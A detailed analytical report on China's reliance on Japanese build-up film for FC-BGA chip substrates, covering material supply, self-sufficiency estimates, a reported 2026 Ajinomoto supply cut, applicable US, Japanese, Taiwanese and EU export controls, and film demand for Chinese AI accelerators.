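Chinese film makers also seem to depend on imported ingredients. 华正新材 says it is working with leading suppliers to switch to Chinese core raw materials for its chip-packaging products, which implies it still imports some. It does not say which of these materials go into CBF. Japanese companies such as Admatechs are the established suppliers of very fine spherical silica, though China's Novoray makes spherical silica too.

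Film makers need little silica. A square metre of film 30 μm thick with 65% silica contains about 43 g of silica and 13 g of resin and hardener. One tonne of silica is enough for 23,000 m² of film, or almost 5,000 panels of 9-2-9 boards. Silica does not degrade, so a Chinese film maker could store several years' supply in a warehouse. Foreign control of silica is therefore a weak point mainly for companies that have not stockpiled it. Finished film would be much harder to stockpile.

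Purity is a bigger problem than quantity for the resin. Manufacturers commonly make epoxy from epichlorohydrin, which leaves traces of chlorine. In a damp board under voltage, chlorine helps copper creep between neighbouring lines until they short-circuit. The gaps between lines in an FC-BGA substrate are only about 12 μm wide. Hongchang has a patent on a low-chlorine epoxy. Its new resin plant in Zhuhai, which began trial production in January 2026, can make 500 tonnes a year of resin for high-speed circuits. If that resin were suitable for build-up film, it would be enough for almost 40 million m² a year, at 13 g of resin per square metre.

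But much of Hongchang's (宏昌电子) work on advanced resins is at an early stage. Ten of the 13 resin projects in its annual report were still in laboratory evaluation. Hongchang was already promoting two others to customers, and one of these aims to match the quality of foreign products, which suggests that Chinese laminate makers still rely on them.

A film maker can't easily change ingredients once customers have approved a film, because a new resin or silica can alter its flow and adhesion, and customers would want to repeat at least some tests. If Huazheng qualifies CBF with Japanese silica, it will have a reason to keep using that silica. A film made from Chinese ingredients from the start might take longer to perfect but would be more useful if imports were cut off.

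The substrate's core is a separate dependence from the film. It usually contains low-expansion glass cloth and BT resin, both of which have long been Japanese specialities. Chinese companies have made more progress on the glass cloth, and two have reached stable volume production, according to 中财网.

### Does China make less than 5% of the film it needs?

James puts China's self-sufficiency in build-up film below 5%. He may have got this figure by subtracting Ajinomoto's world share, which he gives as more than 95%, from 100%. That would be a mistake, because Sekisui, Taiyo Ink and WaferChem also sell film, and a world share doesn't directly measure China's self-sufficiency.

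QYResearch's figures allow a better check of whether mainland China supplies less than 5% of its own film. If Japan makes 98.66% of the world's film, Taiwan and the mainland together make the other 1.34%. Mainland plants use 13.91% of the world's film, so even if the mainland made all of that 1.34% and kept it, it would supply only 9.6% of its own needs. Its share would be below 5% if it made no more than about half of the non-Japanese film, which is plausible because WaferChem is the only non-Japanese company among the main makers QYResearch lists.

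| Mainland's part of non-Japanese output | Share of world film | Share of mainland needs |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.34% | 9.6% |
| Half | 0.67% | 4.8% |
| A quarter | 0.34% | 2.4% |

Five percent of mainland needs is worth about RMB 25 million a year. Huazheng's accounts are consistent with that much CBF revenue but don't show it. "Below 5%" is therefore probably right, and the real share could be 1% or 2%. QYResearch does not say whether its production shares measure area or value. If Chinese film is cheaper than ABF, its share by area would be higher than its share by value.

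Self-sufficiency also varies by grade, which the average doesn't show. Any Chinese film on sale probably goes mostly into simpler products. Leading Interconnect, which has the strongest claim among mainland firms to making large AI boards, uses only ABF in its FC-BGA substrates. CBF was still being validated for computing chips in 2025. China's self-sufficiency in the low-loss film used under AI accelerators is probably close to zero in 2026.

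## What happened when Ajinomoto reportedly cut film supplies to China in 2026?

In August 2026, reports appeared that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would supply them with 30% less ABF because it expected a shortage of capacity. China had banned exports of rare earths to Japan earlier in the year, so the cut could have been retaliation. A real shortage is more likely, though politics may have influenced which customers received less. By late November, the leading Chinese makers of build-up film were still delivering only small batches.

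### Where the report came from

The story's origin is unclear. On 18 August, Li (2026), in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*, called ABF the "latest pressure point" in China's drive for self-reliance. The next day James wrote that Ajinomoto had "reportedly" told mainland customers about the cut, so he was relaying someone else's account. The story had probably surfaced only days earlier. A summary of broker research dated 15 August, 中财网's *AI算力爆发驱动ABF膜量价齐升 国产替代加速* (2026), covers Ajinomoto's monopoly, its expansion and its Chinese rivals but does not mention a cut, even though one would have helped those rivals.

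Three months later, the Chinese brokerage Zhongtai Securities (2026) gave a fuller account in *AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至*. The report gives the month, the size of the cut and the stated reason, but names no customers or film grades and cites no source for these details. Zhongtai treats the cut as fact, but it had little incentive to question the story because it argues that the cut gives Chinese film makers an opening. It is unclear whether Ajinomoto has confirmed the cut.

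The reported 30% supply cut could be a misreported price rise, because DIGITIMES had reported a 30% price rise for the same film in May. However, both James and Zhongtai refer specifically to supply.

### How large a cut?

A 30% cut could be measured against past deliveries or against what customers had ordered. If it was measured against past deliveries, mainland plants would have to reduce production once their stocks ran out. A cut measured against orders could be much milder. A plant growing as fast as Leading Interconnect might order twice as much film as the year before, and would still receive 40% more than that year after a 30% cut. Customers also tend to over-order in a shortage, so a cut from their orders can overstate how much film they lack.

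"Mainland customers" is ambiguous too. If the cut applies to every plant on the mainland, more than half of it probably falls on subsidiaries of Unimicron, Zhen Ding and AT&S, which might be able to get film through their parent companies. If it applies only to mainland-owned makers, it affects at most 41% of the mainland FC-BGA market.

Either way, Ajinomoto would free up little film for other customers. Mainland plants use about 14% of the world's build-up film, so cutting supplies to all of them by 30% would free about 4% of the world total. Cutting supplies only to mainland-owned makers would free less than 2%. Four percent would help in a tight year, but Zhongtai expects demand to grow by about 31% a year, which would absorb the extra film in less than two months.

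### Was Ajinomoto really short of film?

Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, said in June that existing capacity could meet demand until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with a shortage two months later. It also conflicts with Song's report that the lines were already almost full in the second quarter, when Nakamura spoke and before the reported cut.

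Both statements can be true if Nakamura was counting output that Ajinomoto could still add. Ajinomoto's plant in Gunma Prefecture began operating in 2025, and the company is expanding it in stages until 2030. TrendForce's *Japanese Firm Ajinomoto to Invest JPY 25 Billion by 2030* (2025) describes a plan to raise ABF capacity by 50%. Ajinomoto can also run more shifts. If it had just enough capacity in 2024 while working one shift, adding a second shift and 50% more capacity would triple its output.

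Zhongtai forecasts that world demand for the film will grow 2.9-fold, from 14.2 million m² in 2024 to 41.2 million m² in 2028. Tripled output would just cover that, but would fall far short by 2030 if demand kept growing at the same rate, so Ajinomoto presumably expects slower growth.

None of this extra output is available immediately. Ajinomoto would have to staff the new shifts. According to Quartr, it makes only the varnish and outsources the other steps, so its contractors may have to expand too. The company could therefore be short of film in the autumn of 2026 even if it has enough potential capacity for 2030.

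Demand may also have exceeded Ajinomoto's plans. The company raised its full-year forecast on 6 August as AI servers lifted sales of electronic materials, according to *Ajinomoto rides advanced packaging boom as ABF demand surges* (Sherri Wang, 2026).

The Gifu plant will not add supply for years. Ajinomoto is buying the land for about ¥1.2 billion and plans to start construction in 2028 and production in 2032, TrendForce reported. Nakamura has said the plant could open earlier if customers need it, according to Digital Today.

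### Why not just raise the price?

A near-monopolist with full production lines would normally raise its prices. Palliser Capital, a British activist investor, urged Ajinomoto to do so in March. TechNews' *激進投資機構看好味之素壟斷地位，喊 ABF 應調漲逾 30%* (2026) puts the proposed increase at more than 30%.

Nakamura told the Wall Street Journal on 12 June that he had not raised prices and would not do so merely because he could, according to the South Korean news agency Newspim. He argued that if a product becomes too expensive, people develop ways to avoid using it. He also said that the rising cost of copper foil and glass fibre did not justify charging more for ABF, which contains neither, Digital Today reported.

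This is hard to reconcile with the price rise that DIGITIMES reported in May. Taiwanese substrate makers confirmed that Ajinomoto had notified them of the rise, so the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the supply cut. Wccftech's *MSG Maker, Ajinomoto, To Raise Prices By 30%* treats the rise as a market rumour, though.

Nakamura may have chosen his words carefully. The new prices were not due until the third quarter, so in June he could truthfully say he had not raised them. He also left room for increases to cover more expensive solvents or more advanced film. But higher costs alone could not justify 30%. Ajinomoto's electronic materials business, which is mostly ABF, made an operating profit of ¥54.6 billion on sales of ¥100.7 billion in the year to March 2026. Its costs were therefore about 46% of sales, and would have to rise by roughly two-thirds to offset a 30% price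 increase.

The accounts should eventually show who was right. If ABF made up all of those sales and volumes stayed the same, a 30% price rise from July would add about ¥23 billion to both sales and profit by the following March, raising profit from electronic materials by about 40%.

If Ajinomoto did hold its film prices down, demand would have exceeded supply, and the company would have had to choose which customers went short.

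### Politics or a shortage?

The political explanation rests mainly on timing. China banned exports of dual-use goods, including rare earths, to Japan in January during a diplomatic dispute, according to Reuters' *Japan's TDK says affected by China rare earth curbs, making diversification push* (2026). The reported film cut came seven months later, which is slow for retaliation, although governments can take months to agree on a response.

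In September, China imposed deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chipmaking chemical (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japan cries foul as China slaps 99.2% import duty on key chemical*). This adds little to the political case. Duties of this kind usually follow months of investigation, which would have begun before August, so the deposits were probably not a reply to the film cut.

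The Japanese government could prompt a cut without a public order, because its ministries often influence companies through informal requests, known as administrative guidance. A partial cut blamed on capacity might suit a government that wanted to warn Beijing without announcing a ban. Without evidence of such a request, though, this is speculation.

The commercial explanation has more direct support. Song reported on 26 August that Ajinomoto was favouring AI and other high-specification products. The report does not mention a cut to China, but it may describe the same decision. If Ajinomoto gave priority to customers that make advanced boards, those that make simple boards would learn that they were getting less.

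Advance reservations, such as those Flora Wang reported for Nvidia and AMD, could have the same effect. Zhongtai reports that buyers have already reserved part of Ajinomoto's output until 2027. A new substrate maker with small, irregular orders is unlikely to have a reservation.

If Nakamura is right that Ajinomoto restrains its prices to keep rivals out, it would probably cut deliveries only if film were really short or a government had asked it to. Film accounts for about 7% of the value of mainland FC-BGA substrates, so a 30% price rise costs a substrate maker about 2% of its revenue. Losing 30% of its film could cost it 30% of its sales, which is a much stronger reason to test a Chinese film.

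Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If the Japanese government wanted the cut | If film was short |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries to Taiwan and South Korea | No cut | Similar cuts for the same grades |
| Film for AI boards in China | Cut at least as much as other film | Mostly spared |
| Sekisui and other Japanese film makers | Also hold back from China | Take Ajinomoto's lost orders if they have capacity |
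| When Ajinomoto adds output | Cut stays | Cut eases |
| Contact with Japanese ministries | Request or guidance before the notice | None needed |

Even if Ajinomoto applied the same rule everywhere, supplies to China could fall more than supplies to Taiwan or South Korea. If it halved deliveries of film for simple products and left other deliveries unchanged, a customer that used 60% of its film for simple products would lose 30% of its supply, while one that used 20% would lose 10%. A smaller cut in Taiwan would therefore not show that Ajinomoto had singled out China unless customers in both places bought a similar mix of grades.

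Leading Interconnect would make a good test case. Boards for AI, servers and networks brought in about 87% of its FC-BGA revenue in early 2026. If all of these boards count as high-specification products and film use roughly follows revenue, the company would lose at most about 13% of its film under a rule that exempted such products. A 30% cut would therefore have to include film for advanced boards. That would be evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that Ajinomoto exempted high-specification products, although it might still have supplied customers who had reserved film first.

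The two explanations can both be partly true. A shortage would force Ajinomoto to supply some customers less film, and it might choose Chinese customers because it expected to lose their business to a future export ban anyway.

### How Chinese companies responded

The reported cut gave Chinese substrate makers a reason to test local films sooner, but little progress was visible by late November. According to Zhongtai, two films had reached small-batch supply, CBF from Huazheng and NBF from Newfield, which is part of the Lotus Holdings group. Two unlisted Guangdong companies, EPS and Hinnotech, had sent samples to customers for testing.

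Huazheng had therefore not moved beyond the stage that brokers reported in August. Newfield may have advanced, but its stage in April was unclear. Zhongtai argues in its note that Chinese films are ready to replace imports, so it had good reason to highlight any large orders, but it reports none.

Three months is also too short to judge whether qualification has become faster, since a single endurance test takes about half that time. The first sign of faster qualification would probably be more customers starting trials, which companies seldom disclose.

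Equipment could delay the response even after customers approve a film. Film makers spread the varnish through a long, narrow die, whose surface must be smooth to within 0.1 μm. According to Zhongtai, Chinese equipment does not yet meet that standard, so a company that won large orders might need foreign machinery to fill them.

The effect on substrate makers is harder to see because Leading Interconnect's listing figures end in March and Fastprint's half-year figures end in June, before the reported cut. A fall in output in the second half of 2026 would suggest that film was running out, especially at Leading Interconnect, which had plenty of orders. A fall at Fastprint could be hard to attribute to film because the company was already short of customers.

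Prices don't isolate the effect either. Wccftech reported that substrate prices would rise 5–10% in the second half of 2026 and spot prices were already up more than 30%, but it attributed this to the general shortage. A price rise in mainland China after August could have the same cause.

Sekisui may be the quickest alternative for mainland plants, because its film has already passed tests that Chinese films have yet to pass. Zhongtai says Sekisui supplies Toppan in Japan and Nan Ya in Taiwan. Mainland plants would still have to test the film on their own boards, and Sekisui might not have much to spare. Switching would make them less dependent on Ajinomoto, but they would still rely on a Japanese supplier.

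## Do present export controls cover substrates and films?

As of early December 2026, no export-control list in the United States, Japan, Taiwan or the European Union appears to name FC-BGA substrates or build-up film, so most sales of either to China need no licence. The exceptions depend mainly on the customer. The most important is Huawei, the Chinese electronics group that designs the Ascend AI chips. A plant in Taiwan, or even in Shenzhen, may need a licence under US rules to sell a substrate for a Huawei chip if the plant relies on certain US technology.

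### What the American list names

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes a type of product and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. A product under US jurisdiction that matches no entry is classified as EAR99, and exporters can usually send it to China without a licence.

AI chips come under entry 3A090. In the version published in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the main threshold is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second reaches it. A bare substrate does no calculations, so it scores zero. Once a packaging company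 mounts a powerful enough chip on it, the substrate becomes part of a controlled product.

Entry 3B001 is the main one for chipmaking machines. It uses the word "substrate" many times, but for silicon wafers and the blanks for photomasks. Some of its items resemble steps in a substrate plant without matching them:

| Step in a substrate plant | Nearest machines in 3B001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
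| Printing the wiring pattern | Wafer lithography, for features of 45 nm or less in the case of ordinary deep-ultraviolet machines | Substrate lines of 9 μm are 200 times as wide |
| Depositing copper | Cobalt plating for wafers; copper deposition combined with a cobalt or ruthenium layer | Substrate plants plate copper onto resin |
| Making vias | Plasma etching of deep holes in silicon | Substrate plants drill resin with a laser |
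| Desmear and final etch | Wet tools that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon | Substrate plants dissolve resin and copper |
| Laminating film | None | – |

Entries 3B993 and 3B994 cover other semiconductor manufacturing equipment, with 3B994 specifically for machines that enable advanced chip production. A laminator for resin film would not fit well in either. A lower-level entry, 3B992, more broadly covers equipment for inspecting or testing electronic components and materials, which might include an electrical tester for finished substrates. Exporters don't normally need a licence to send 3B992 equipment to China, but the entry could matter for boards made with such a tester, as explained below.

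The list's electronic materials include photoresists and wafers with specially grown layers, but not epoxy film. The closest listed resin is probably bismaleimide, which is controlled while it can still melt and is an ingredient of the BT resin in many cores. It could be unclear whether that control covers a build-up film with enough bismaleimide, but the resin in most build-up film is mainly epoxy.

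### When the customer matters more than the product

BIS also restricts sales by customer. For companies on the Entity List, the licence requirement usually covers anything under US jurisdiction, even an EAR99 product. But film from Japan and boards from Taiwan are not normally under US jurisdiction. They would be if controlled American content made up enough of their value, usually more than 25% for sales to China, but that is unlikely for either.

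The foreign direct product rules extend that jurisdiction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they can cover a foreign product made directly with certain US technology or software. They can also cover a product from a foreign plant if the plant, or a major component of it, was made with such technology or software. Each rule adds a second test based on the product's type, destination or user.

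The Huawei rule has a broad second test, which is met when the seller knows that a product will go into a part or piece of equipment that Huawei makes, buys or orders. Huawei does not have to be the buyer, so a substrate sold to an unlisted packaging company for a Huawei chip would meet this test. A similar rule covers Chinese AI chip developers that BIS has marked in the same way on the Entity List, including 13 organisations it added in October 2023.

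The first test is harder to apply to a substrate plant. A "major component" of a plant is a machine essential to production, including test equipment. A plant that tests every board before shipping could therefore come under the rule because of a single tester, if the tester's maker used the specified US technology. That technology includes some for lower-level equipment, so the tester's classification matters. The answer depends on the machines in each plant.

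A company that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an official classification of its product. BIS can also notify a company, without being asked, that a foreign-made product meets one of these rules and needs a licence. Its regulations have stated this explicitly since January 2025.

Two other rules seem relevant but probably do not cover substrates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the first in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It targets companies that support advanced chip production in China, initially 16 organisations, and covers chipmaking machines and related items rather than boards. The second covers advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

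For now, Entity List restrictions do not automatically apply to unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it then suspended the rule for a year. In November 2026, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a substrate maker selling to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company has to check whether the parent is also involved in the sale.

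### The January 2025 rule for chipmakers and packagers

BIS wrote its January 2025 rule to stop Chinese companies from obtaining AI chips by understating what they had ordered. A customer could order a chip just small enough to avoid suspicion, then hire a packaging company to combine it with others into a product above the legal limit.

The rule starts from a presumption. When a chipmaker or a contract packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14 nm or newer process, it must treat the chip as a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

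- An approved or authorised chip designer certifies that the chip's performance is below the limits.
- The chipmaker packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and certifies that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS gives the same certificate.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The simplest way to count the transistors is to multiply the area of each advanced logic die by the transistor density of its manufacturing process and add the results. At an illustrative 100 million transistors per mm², a package with one 250 mm² die counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit, while a package with two counts as 50 billion, which is over it.

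None of this applies directly to a company that only makes substrates. The presumption binds only "front-end fabricators", which create circuits on wafers, and contract packaging companies, which assemble, package and test chips. The definition of a packaging company also mentions "third-party manufacturing" in general terms, but such a company's responsibilities all concern finished chips. A bare substrate contains no chip, so the presumption could not apply to it.

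The presence of Shinko, a substrate maker, on BIS's original list of approved packaging companies does not necessarily mean that the rule covers substrates. Shinko also packages chips, and the list does not include other substrate makers such as Unimicron, Ibiden, AT&S or Zhen Ding.

The rule can still affect where substrates go. A packaging company headquartered in mainland China cannot get BIS approval, so a designer that needs an approved packager's certificate has to hire another company, and the substrates for its chip will go there instead. Substrate plants in the mainland could lose some orders as a result, especially if they mostly supply Chinese packagers.

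The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the system in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parents are based. The obligations still fall on chipmakers and packagers.

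### Japan

Japan has two kinds of export control. List control requires a licence to export named goods, regardless of the buyer. Catch-all control requires a licence for most other industrial goods, but only if the exporter or the government sees a risk that someone will use them for weapons.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) runs both. Japan's list largely follows international agreements, although in 2023 Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment on its own initiative. The cabinet revised the list again in November 2025 to reflect international agreements, according to METI (2025). The additions included peptide-synthesis equipment, alloy powders and a type of programmable chip. The list does not appear to name epoxy build-up film.

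Film falls within the broad range of goods subject to Japan's catch-all controls. Since 9 October 2025, Japan has divided these goods into two categories, according to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). The higher-risk category includes certain semiconductors. Exporters must now judge for themselves the risk that some goods will be used in conventional weapons, and the law firm Baker McKenzie gives machine tools, integrated circuits and drone parts as examples.

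Build-up film is none of these, so it probably belongs in the other category. For goods in that category, exporters need a conventional-weapons licence mainly when METI notifies them. Exporters still have to consider nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles for goods in both categories.

METI also publishes an End User List of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons work. METI says an exporter selling to one of them needs a licence unless the goods will clearly not be used for such work. In September 2025, the ministry added 87 organisations, bringing the total to 835 in 15 countries and regions, according to MLex's *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns* (2025).

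Japan could therefore stop particular shipments of film without changing its list, but only if it could link them to weapons. That link would be hard to make for a chip that runs a commercial chatbot and easier for one in a data centre used by the Chinese army, though the film maker may never learn where the chip went. Adding film to the list, as the government did with chipmaking equipment, would be a more natural way to control all film sales to China.

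There is no sign that Japan used either method in the reported August cut.

### Taiwan

Taiwan keeps its own list of restricted customers for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities. It added Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and some of their subsidiaries on 10 June 2025, Nusca (2025) reported. The update added 601 organisations and brought the total to 10,844, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025).

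Accounts differ on which goods need a permit under the listing. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Taiwanese companies need government approval to ship "anything" to a listed organisation. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025), a summary of the official statement, limits the requirement to "controlled items". Taiwan's list of controlled goods probably does not name substrates, since it is based on much the same international agreements as the others. On the narrower reading, a Taiwanese company might therefore be able to ship a substrate to Huawei without a permit.

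The broader reading seems more likely because Taiwan already requires permits for strategic high-tech goods, whoever the customer is. A customer list limited to those goods would add little except closer scrutiny. But the narrower wording comes from a summary of the ministry's statement, so a careful exporter would ask the ministry before shipping.

Under either reading, the listing does not seem to cover the Taiwanese companies' subsidiaries in mainland China. It applies to exporters in Taiwan, and customs inspections enforce it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Economic Affairs updated strategic high technology goods export entity management*. Taiwan has more influence over the parent companies, which need its approval to invest in the mainland. It could also require permits for equipment or know-how that they send to their subsidiaries.

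### The European Union and Austria

The EU's main law on civilian goods with military uses, Regulation 2021/821, covers exports from the EU. It does not normally apply to the boards that AT&S sells from Chongqing, because they have never been in the EU. It does apply to machines, materials and technical know-how that AT&S sends from Austria to Chongqing.

The EU's common list draws on the same international agreements as Japan's and appears to have no entry for organic package substrates, build-up film or the know-how to make them. The regulation also has a catch-all for unlisted goods meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in countries under an arms embargo. It is doubtful whether China counts as such a country, because the EU's embargo on it rests on a 1989 political declaration.

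Austria could impose controls without waiting for the rest of the EU. The regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands did this in 2023 for certain chipmaking machines. An Austrian control on substrate know-how would slow the transfer of new production methods to Chongqing but would not affect the boards already in production there.

### Three sales, step by step

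The table gives the likely position for three typical sales.

| Sale | Licence for an ordinary commercial order | Who might need a licence in other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese film to a Taiwanese-owned plant in Shenzhen | None | The Japanese exporter, from METI, if there is a weapons risk |
| A board from that plant to a Chinese packager | None | The Shenzhen plant, from BIS, if the board is for Huawei or a similarly marked company |
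| A board made in Taiwan for a Huawei-designed chip | – | The Taiwanese maker, from Taiwan's government, BIS or both |

Japanese film bound for Shenzhen would typically be sold by Ajinomoto's film subsidiary to a plant like Leading Interconnect's. Film does not appear to be on Japan's control list, so the exporter would check the end use and the customer under the catch-all rules. Boards for commercial servers raise no obvious weapons concern, so the film could ship without a licence if the plant is not on the End User List and METI has not sent the exporter a notice.

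It is unclear how far along the supply chain the exporter has to look. The plant turns the film into a board, a packager mounts a chip on it, and someone else buys the computer. If the exporter learns that a particular batch is for a military computer, it has a much stronger reason to consult METI than if it knows only that the plant sells to many Chinese customers.

The plant's Taiwanese owner makes no difference under the Japanese rules, and Taiwan has no export to control. American law would matter if the exporter knew the film was for Huawei boards, and the exporter would then have to check whether its own coating or inspection machines met the technology test.

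The sale of a board from Shenzhen to a Chinese packager takes place entirely within China, so Japanese, Taiwanese and EU export rules do not normally apply. American rules can apply, because BIS also regulates goods under US jurisdiction when they are transferred within a foreign country. If neither the packager nor the chip designer is listed, the board would probably be outside that jurisdiction.

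A board for a Huawei chip meets the second part of the Huawei test, so the plant would need a BIS licence if an essential machine, even a tester, was made with the specified technology. The favourable opinion from Qunce's lawyers does not settle the matter for other plants, because Qunce's own plants may not meet the technology test, or its listed customers may not be marked for these rules.

On the broader reading of the 2025 listing, a Taiwanese company needs a Taiwanese permit to ship a board for a Huawei chip directly to Huawei. In practice, it would probably ship the board to a packaging company. If that company is not listed, it is unclear whether Huawei's role as the chip's designer is enough to require a permit. It is also unclear whether shipping to a Huawei subsidiary that Taiwan has not named requires one.

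The maker also has to consider American law, under which the packager's status matters less. If the maker knows the board is for Huawei and its plant meets the technology test, it needs a BIS licence, even if it has a Taiwanese permit.

Different rules could apply once Qunce takes over Unimicron's mainland orders. If an order for Huawei chip substrates moved from Taiwan to Suzhou, the substrates would no longer pass through Taiwanese customs, but they could still need a US licence.

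### Proposals to extend the controls

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed export controls specifically on package substrates or build-up film. The most active debate is in the US Congress, where lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By December, the measures had gained the support of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that he had backed a group of bills for the first time. The report describes the bills as stronger restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China and does not mention substrates or film.

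BIS could also act without Congress by adding a new entry to its control list or by making more Chinese chip designers subject to the foreign direct product rules. Its November 2026 rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

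## How much film and substrate would China's AI accelerators need?

China's AI accelerators probably need about 400,000 m² of build-up film in 2026, less than 2% of what the world uses. That estimate assumes two million packages and could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, mainly because the size and layer count of Huawei's substrates are not public. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits output well before film or substrates do.

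### What is under a Chinese accelerator?

TechInsights (2025), a company that takes chips apart, has examined Huawei's Ascend 910C but released the results only to subscribers. No public source appears to give the substrate's maker, layer count or film for any Ascend chip, or for any accelerator from Cambricon or Hygon, two other Chinese chip designers. Nearly all of them probably use ABF, given Ajinomoto's market share.

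The substrate makers are hard to identify because chip designers often get their substrates through packaging companies. Qunce and Leading Interconnect both sell mainly to packaging companies, so either could be supplying substrates for Huawei's Ascend chips. Qunce's links to companies on the US Entity List would be consistent with this, but it does not name Huawei.

Wccftech reported that a teardown of Huawei's Kunpeng 930, a server CPU, found a package of about 77.5 × 58.0 mm. That is nearly as large as Intel's Ponte Vecchio, so Huawei has a source of large substrates.

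The area of the 910C's silicon gives a rough idea of its substrate's size. The chip has two processor dies of about 665 mm² each and 128 GB of memory, according to the research group Epoch AI. If the memory comes in eight 16 GB stacks of about 110 mm² each, the silicon covers at least 2,200 mm². That is about 60% of a substrate 60 mm square or 35% of one 80 mm square. Either size is plausible. The older Ascend 910 also carried an input/output die and two dummy dies, according to *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* in Tom's Hardware, so the 910C's silicon area may be larger.

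The 910C may also need more wiring in its substrate than its size suggests. TrendForce reports that it has two separate interposers joined through the organic substrate. Traffic between the two halves would then run through the build-up layers, rather than through a single interposer as in most large accelerators.

### How many accelerators will China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It builds the estimate from the memory available for each model:

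| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from China's CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 240,000 may be too high. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Huawei's plans were also lower a year earlier. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, which would make 800,000 packages at two dies each.

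JP Morgan expected 300,000 to 350,000 Cambricon chips in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Cambricon's own target for 2026 is 500,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

Huawei's 2027 output depends largely on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI uses forecasts in which CXMT processes 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027. If production rises steadily, a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip, and Huawei's share falls from 75% to 70%, Chinese HBM would be enough for about 3.5 times as many chips in 2027 as in 2026, or 840,000 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT. If the 2027 chips carry twice as much memory, it would be enough for half as many. Another 750,000 chips without HBM would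 bring Huawei's total to between 1.2 and 1.6 million.

Adding Cambricon gives 1.8 to 2.0 million packages in 2026 and 1.6 to 2.1 million in 2027. The 2027 figure could be higher if smuggling continues. Hygon, Baidu, Alibaba and others would add to both years' totals, but reliable unit counts for them are scarce. Two million is a reasonable round estimate for either year.

### From packages to square metres

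A substrate 80 mm square with nine build-up layers on each side contains 18 × 0.0064 = 0.115 m² of film. If substrates fill 75% of the panel and half of them pass the final test, each good substrate uses 0.115 ÷ (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.31 m². A million packages would then need about 307,000 m².

Some of those assumptions can be replaced with figures from real boards and plants. The table uses the 515 × 515 mm panel from the Meritz figures that Song reported:

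| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 77.5 × 58 mm | 80 × 80 mm | 100 × 100 mm |
| Build-up layers per side | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Boards per panel | 48 | 36 | 20 |
| Yield | 90% | 67% | 50% |
| Film per good board | 0.07 m² | 0.20 m² | 0.58 m² |
| Film for two million packages | 150,000 m² | 400,000 m² | 1,170,000 m² |

The low case uses the size of the Kunpeng 930, a layer count close to the average that Leading Interconnect seems to ship, and the yield Fastprint reports for small batches. The middle case keeps the 80 mm board but fits 36 on a panel, covering 87% of the panel. Its yield is about the lowest share of panels that Leading Interconnect seems to have delivered in 2025. The high case uses the largest board that Leading Interconnect claims to mass-produce with 24 layers, and assumes that half fail.

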